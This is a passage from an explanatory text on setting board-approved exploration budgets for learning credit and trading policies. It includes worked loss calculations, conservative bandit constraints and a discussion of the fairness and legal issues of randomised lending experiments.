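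Suppose a bank could lose $100 million before breaching its capital requirements. The board might accept a loss of up to $40 million in a severe recession and allocate $15 million of that to consumer lending. The managers of consumer lending would then divide the $15 million among credit cards, car loans and other products.

The board approves a written statement of the bank's risk appetite. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer help write it and turn it into limits. The chief risk officer monitors the limits independently of the businesses that take the risks. Business heads must report breaches promptly, and the chief risk officer takes serious ones to the board. The Financial Stability Board found that boards that approve the statement tend to understand it better than boards that merely note it. It suggests that supervisors read board minutes to check that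 directors did not "rubber stamp" management's proposal.

The US Volcker rule restricts banks from trading for their own profit. One part of it, the SEC's *Permitted underwriting and market making-related activities* (2023), requires banks with large trading businesses to set limits for each desk that makes markets or underwrites new securities. Any trade that would exceed a limit needs review and approval. To raise a limit, even temporarily, the bank needs a documented analysis and an independent review of that analysis.

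A temporary increase also needs an expiry date, or staff may forget to reverse it, as they did at Citigroup.

### Exploration as a planned loss

A lender that makes an exploratory loan expects to lose money on it and hopes the information will be worth more than the loss. In most businesses, the person responsible for profits would make that decision, but in a learning system it can depend on a setting such as ε, which an engineer chose to make training work.

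The cost of that setting depends on the size of the loans. In the earlier example, an ε of 2% cost the lender about $5,400 a month on loans of $1,000. If the lender started making loans of $5,000, the same setting would cost $27,000 a month, with no change to the learning program. An engineer can estimate how many loans the policy needs to learn from, but whoever would have to explain the loss should decide whether that learning is worth $27,000 a month.

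### The closest existing practice

American banks already limit a kind of loan that resembles exploration. The OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, counts a loan to someone below the bank's minimum credit score as an exception to policy. Banks typically cap exceptions by dollar amount or by number per month, and the OCC tells examiners to look at how those loans perform. If these loans do better than expected, management may consider changing the policy.

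A bank has something close to an exploration budget if it makes a capped number of loans below its cut-off and can use the results to adjust the cut-off. However, loan officers usually choose who gets these exceptions, so the results are a biased guide to other applicants. Any learning is also a by-product, because banks make exceptions to deal with unusual cases.

Other guidance supports parts of the idea. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending* says a card issuer may reduce its risk by piloting a new strategy. The CFA Institute's *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends hard limits, approvals and a kill switch for learned policies. In *Test, learn, adjust*, a report on a lending conference, Theo Youngman, who works for a banking software company, describes lenders moving from large policy changes to small, structured experiments.

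Searches up to early December 2026 found no regulator that asks for an exploration budget by name, and no bank or trading firm that publicly says it approves one. Some firms may do so privately or under another name. There is therefore no public record of how well such budgets work.

The formal American standards for risk appetite apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The OCC (2025) proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, so the standards may soon cover fewer banks, though a search found no final rule. A smaller bank can still set an exploration budget, since it needs only a board or committee with the authority to reject a proposed budget.

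### A proposal for 600 loans

Suppose a lender wants to make 100 exploratory loans of $2,000 a month, each for one year, to applicants just below its cut-off. It expects 25% of them to default. It loses 80% of the principal after a default and earns a 12% margin on a repaid loan. The expected loss on each loan is

ℓ = A × [p × d − (1 − p) × m],

where A is the amount lent, p is the probability of default, d is the share lost after a default, and m is the margin. This gives 2,000 × (0.25 × 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.12) = $220 a loan, or $22,000 a month. The loans would break even at a default rate of m/(d + m), or about 13%.

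The lender suspects that applicants with steady bank deposits, who make up a fifth of this group, are much safer than their scores suggest. Its request for a budget might look like this:

| Item | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Question | Do applicants with steady deposits default less than 13% of the time? |
| Permitted action | A one-year loan of $2,000 at the ordinary interest rate |
| Customers | A random sample of applicants just below the cut-off who pass every other rule |
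| Period | Six months of lending, with the last results a year later |
| Exposure | No more than $1.2 million lent |
| Expected loss | $132,000 |
| Stress loss | $408,000, if half the borrowers default |
| Owner | The head of consumer lending |
| Stopping rule | No new loans if more than 10 of any month's 100 borrowers miss their first payment |

The approver needs to see both loss figures. Even if the 25% estimate is right, there is about an even chance that the actual loss will exceed $132,000. The stress loss shows how much the lender might lose in a recession. The maximum loss is higher, at $960,000, if all 600 borrowers defaulted.

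The size of the lender determines who should approve the request. At the bank that allocated $15 million to consumer lending, a stress loss of $408,000 is less than 3% of the allocation, so a credit committee could approve the request within the board's agreed total for exploration. At a lender with $2 million of capital, the same loss is about a fifth of capital, so the board should decide.

The chief risk officer should also add up the stress losses of all the bank's experiments. Ten experiments like this one could lose about $4 million together, because a recession would affect all of them at once.

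### Counting losses before they appear

A budget that counts only realised losses does not work for loans whose outcomes take a long time to appear. If the lender makes 100 loans a month and outcomes take a year, it will have lent $2.4 million, with an expected loss of $264,000, before it sees the first result.

Suppose the lender plans to stop when realised losses reach the approved $132,000. It records no losses for the first year and then about $22,000 a month. By the time it reaches the limit, after 17 months, it has made 1,700 loans with a total expected loss of $374,000, almost three times the approved amount.

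The budget must therefore include commitments:

Budget used = realised losses + expected losses on unfinished loans + expected losses on open offers.

Realised losses here are net of the margin on repaid exploratory loans. Before each new offer, the gateway adds the offer's expected loss to the total and blocks the offer if the sum exceeds the budget. With this formula, the lender stops after six months and 600 loans, as planned.

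The amount used can also rise when the lender makes no new loans. Suppose it has made 500 loans, which use $110,000 of the budget, and early missed payments raise its estimate of the default rate from 25% to 30%. The expected loss per loan rises from $220 to $312, so the same 500 loans now use $156,000. The lender has exceeded its budget and can't recall the loans. It should stop making new ones and report the breach, and the approver can then decide whether the remaining 100 are still worth making.

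If losses are lower than expected, the lender should not automatically spend the difference on more loans. The approver agreed to pay for the answer to one question, so the lender must submit a new request to study another.

### A limit tied to the baseline's profit

Some researchers set the limit as a share of what the baseline would have earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their constraint is

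Σ μ(aₛ) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t at every time t,

where the sum covers all rounds s up to t. μ(aₛ) is the expected reward of the action chosen in round s, μ₀ is the baseline's expected reward, and α is the share the company is willing to give up.

Suppose the baseline earns $100 a round and α is 10%. The company must average at least $90, so each round with the baseline adds $10 to its allowance. Trying an action that earns $60 uses $30 of that allowance. An untested action might earn nothing, which would use $90, so the algorithm plays the baseline for nine rounds before trying one. As results come in, it replaces the zero estimate with the low end of a confidence interval and can explore more often.

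Wu and colleagues proved that this constraint adds a term of order

K × L / (α × μ₀)

to regret, where K is the number of alternatives and L grows slowly with the number of rounds. Halving α therefore doubles the added term. If the company instead saved up a large allowance first and then explored freely, the constraint would multiply its regret. The researchers also proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than theirs. In a simulation where the best alternative earned 20% more than the baseline, their algorithm eventually did nearly as well as one with no constraint.

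A lender could apply the same rule to its monthly profit. If ordinary lending earns $300,000 a month and α is 10%, the lender can lose $30,000 a month on exploration, which covers the $22,000 in the example. But unused allowance accumulates, so after a year without exploration the lender could lose $390,000 on experiments in the thirteenth month, more than a normal month's profit, and still comply. It therefore also needs a monthly ceiling on exploration losses.

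The rule also applies to expected rewards and holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so actual profits can fall further through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the constraint to the rewards actually received.

The basic method also assumes that rewards arrive immediately and that their averages stay the same. Neither assumption holds in lending, where the outcome of a one-year loan may not be known for a year and a recession can start in the meantime. The formula also needs a profitable baseline. If the baseline loses $100,000 a month, 90% of that is a loss of $90,000, so the baseline itself violates the constraint.

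Later work covers cases closer to real lending and trading. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) compares the learning policy with a baseline that can choose a different action each time, as a lender does for different applicants. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when decisions affect one another, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the allowance at once. For example, if an exploring policy has fallen far behind on a large order, the baseline starts from that bad position and may do worse than usual for a while.

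### Choosing how likely an overrun may be

A firm can also fix a ceiling on the actual loss and the probability of exceeding it. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balance Risk and Reward*, developed such a method for technology companies that release a product update to more and more users. If B is the budget and δ is the accepted chance of overspending, the method chooses the size of each stage so that

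P(total loss ≥ B) ≤ δ.

The program divides δ among the stages. With four equal stages and a δ of 5%, the probability that a stage uses up the remaining budget may be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or about 1.3%. Before each stage, the program revises its estimate of the update's effect and calculates the largest group that stays within this limit, up to half of the users. If the update looks harmless, the groups grow quickly.

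Suppose the lender wants only a 1.3% chance of losing more than $132,000 in the first stage. It estimates a default rate of 25%, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Under a normal approximation, it can make about 290 loans. Their expected loss is only about $64,000, and the rest of the budget covers bad luck and error in the estimate. If the lender budgeted only for expected losses, it could make 600 loans.

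Each stage of the method can start only after the results of the previous one are known. With one-year loans, four stages would take at least four years, so the lender would probably use the calculation once, to choose the size of a single experiment.

### A budget for patient orders

Trading results arrive within minutes, so a trading budget can be daily. Suppose a broker wants to learn how often patient orders for 5,000 shares fill. It allows four a day and expects each to cost 2 cents a share more than buying immediately. The expected extra cost is $100 an order, $400 a day and $8,000 over 20 trading days.

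If an order doesn't fill and the price rises, the policy buys immediately once the price is 25 cents higher. One order can therefore lose about $1,250, barring a sudden jump in the price. The broker sets a daily ceiling of $2,000. If the program checks only the losses so far, the policy could lose $1,900, send another order and finish the day $3,150 down. The program should instead reserve $1,250 before each order and release whatever the order doesn't use. Once the day's losses exceed $750, exploration stops until the next morning.

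The broker could compensate its clients by crediting each one with the expected 2 cents a share. This would also put the cost of exploration in the broker's own accounts, where its managers would notice it.

### Differences from other risk limits

An exploration budget needs a minimum size as well as a maximum. A bank that uses only half of a risk limit has taken less risk, but a lender that uses only a tenth of its exploration budget may have wasted the money. In the example, 600 loans would include about 120 to applicants with steady deposits. If their true default rate is 8%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, and the result should be about two standard errors below the break-even rate of 13%. With 60 loans, only about 12 would go to this group, and the standard error would be almost 8 points. The lender would expect to lose $13,200 without getting a useful answer.

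A lender can also waste money by making too many loans. All 600 loans give a standard error of about 1.8 points on the overall default rate. But if the lender only wanted to know whether the whole group was profitable, 100 loans would usually be enough, because at that sample size a default rate of 25% is almost three standard errors above break-even. The other 500 loans would all be within the limit, but they would have an expected loss of $110,000 and would not change the decision.

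The approver should therefore ask what the lender would do differently after each possible result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that applicants with steady deposits default only 8% of the time. Each loan to them would earn about $93, so 3,000 loans a year would earn about $278,000. A 30% chance of that is worth about $84,000 a year. On average, the experiment pays for itself if the lender can use the answer for about 19 months.

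The lender should name the group before it sees the results. If it instead searched 20 groups that all just broke even, with a 5% chance of a false finding in each, it could expect one to look profitable by luck.

Most importantly, borrowers lose too when loans fail. If 25% of the 600 borrowers default, that is 150 people. The Financial Stability Board says that risk limits should take customers' interests into account, and a budget can do this directly by capping the expected number of defaults. That cap might lead the lender to test safer applicants first. At a 16% default rate, the expected loss on 600 loans would be about $33,000, with 96 expected defaults, but the lender would learn less about riskier applicants.

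### Objections to a budget

A policy that has to wait for a committee's approval will learn more slowly. The delay matters little for one-year loans, where a two-week approval is short compared with the wait for results, but it matters more in trading. A trading firm can approve a standing budget every quarter and let the desk choose the experiments, requiring new approval only for a new market, a new type of action or a larger amount. Youngman describes lenders moving in this direction, with lighter controls for low-risk uses and clearer escalation for material changes.

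The figures may also look more precise than they are. The lender is running the experiment because it doesn't know the default rate, so its expected loss is partly a guess. The 600 loans will lose about $22,000 if the true rate is 15% and about $242,000 if it is 35%. The request should give this range. The cap on exposure is more reliable, because the lender knows exactly how much it has lent.

Exploration is a harder problem when nobody labels it as such. A retrained policy may start approving people whom the previous version refused, and the lender will learn from those loans just as it would from random ones. Under the earlier illustrative retraining thresholds, a new version that changes up to 1% of decisions needs only automated tests. For a lender with 10,000 applicants a month, such a version could add 100 approvals a month, as many as in the whole exploration programme.

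The lender can deal with this by charging every decision to the budget according to its effect:

Charge = the larger of 0 and (value of the best-looking action − value of the chosen action).

Refusing an applicant is worth $0 and approving one with an estimated 25% default risk is worth −$220, so the charge is $220. The formula also works for Thompson sampling and optimistic methods, which don't mark particular actions as experiments.

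The charge depends on which model's estimates the lender uses. If the retrained policy puts the applicant's default risk at 10%, approval looks profitable and the charge is zero. The risk department should therefore calculate the charge with the last approved model. Once the lender has fully validated the new version, that version becomes the standard and its approvals stop counting as exploration. Some harmless improvements will use up budget in the meantime, but this is acceptable because it prevents a desk from avoiding the limit by retraining.

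Loan officers may also explore too little if, like the South African loan officers, they are paid partly according to repayment, so a lender should leave exploratory loans out of such bonuses. Data scientists rewarded for improving the model may explore too much, so their rewards should take into account the cost of the loans they used.

### Experiments on borrowers

In a randomised experiment, a computer selects some applicants by lottery to receive loans they would otherwise be refused. The lottery should relax only the score cut-off. Applicants must first pass the affordability test and meet every legal requirement, and the lender should not randomly refuse anyone it would normally approve.

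Even so, a European lender might struggle to justify a loan with an estimated 25% default risk, since it must assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest. An applicant who can afford the payments today may still lose a job, and the data the lender gains from the loan doesn't benefit that applicant. This is another reason to start with small loans to applicants just below the cut-off.

The lender should tell applicants who win the draw that they failed its usual test, and let them decline the offer without any effect on later applications. There is a case for not asking for their consent, since they requested a loan and are getting one on ordinary terms. But without being told, they may reasonably take the approval as a sign that the lender expects them to repay.

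The CFA Institute suggests an opt-in, audits for bias and caps on penalties when learned policies design consumer prices and products. The same protections make sense for lending experiments, though they can affect the results. People who opt in after a warning may be more careful than average, or more desperate. If the lender plans to give future customers the same warning, the experiment will still measure the right group. Waiving late fees would reduce the harm to borrowers, but the lender would then learn only how people repay without them.

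A random draw treats people more equally than an officer's discretion because everyone in the band has the same chance, but it doesn't remove unfairness in the score that defines the band. The OCC lists the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Truth in Lending Act and the bans on unfair or deceptive practices among the laws that apply to credit cards, and a lender has no obvious reason to expect an exemption for experiments. An offer might count as deceptive if it implied that the borrower had met the usual standard.

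Random interest rates are harder to defend than random approvals. If two identical applicants each borrow $2,000 for a year and one's rate is 4 percentage points higher, that borrower pays $80 more in interest and gets nothing in return. A lender can test prices more fairly by giving random discounts from its ordinary rate.

American applicants who lose the draw must still be able to get specific reasons for the refusal. The main reasons are probably the factors that lowered their scores, since a higher score would have qualified them for the loan without a draw. But the draw also affected the outcome, which creates the same difficulty as a second-look model. The lender should settle the wording of the reasons with its lawyers before the first draw.

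Repayment records won't show whether the loans helped the people who received them. Karlan and Zinman needed a household survey to find that out in South Africa. A lender that experiments on 600 borrowers could budget for a similar survey of everyone in the draw. If the loans are profitable but leave borrowers worse off, the lender should not expand the programme.
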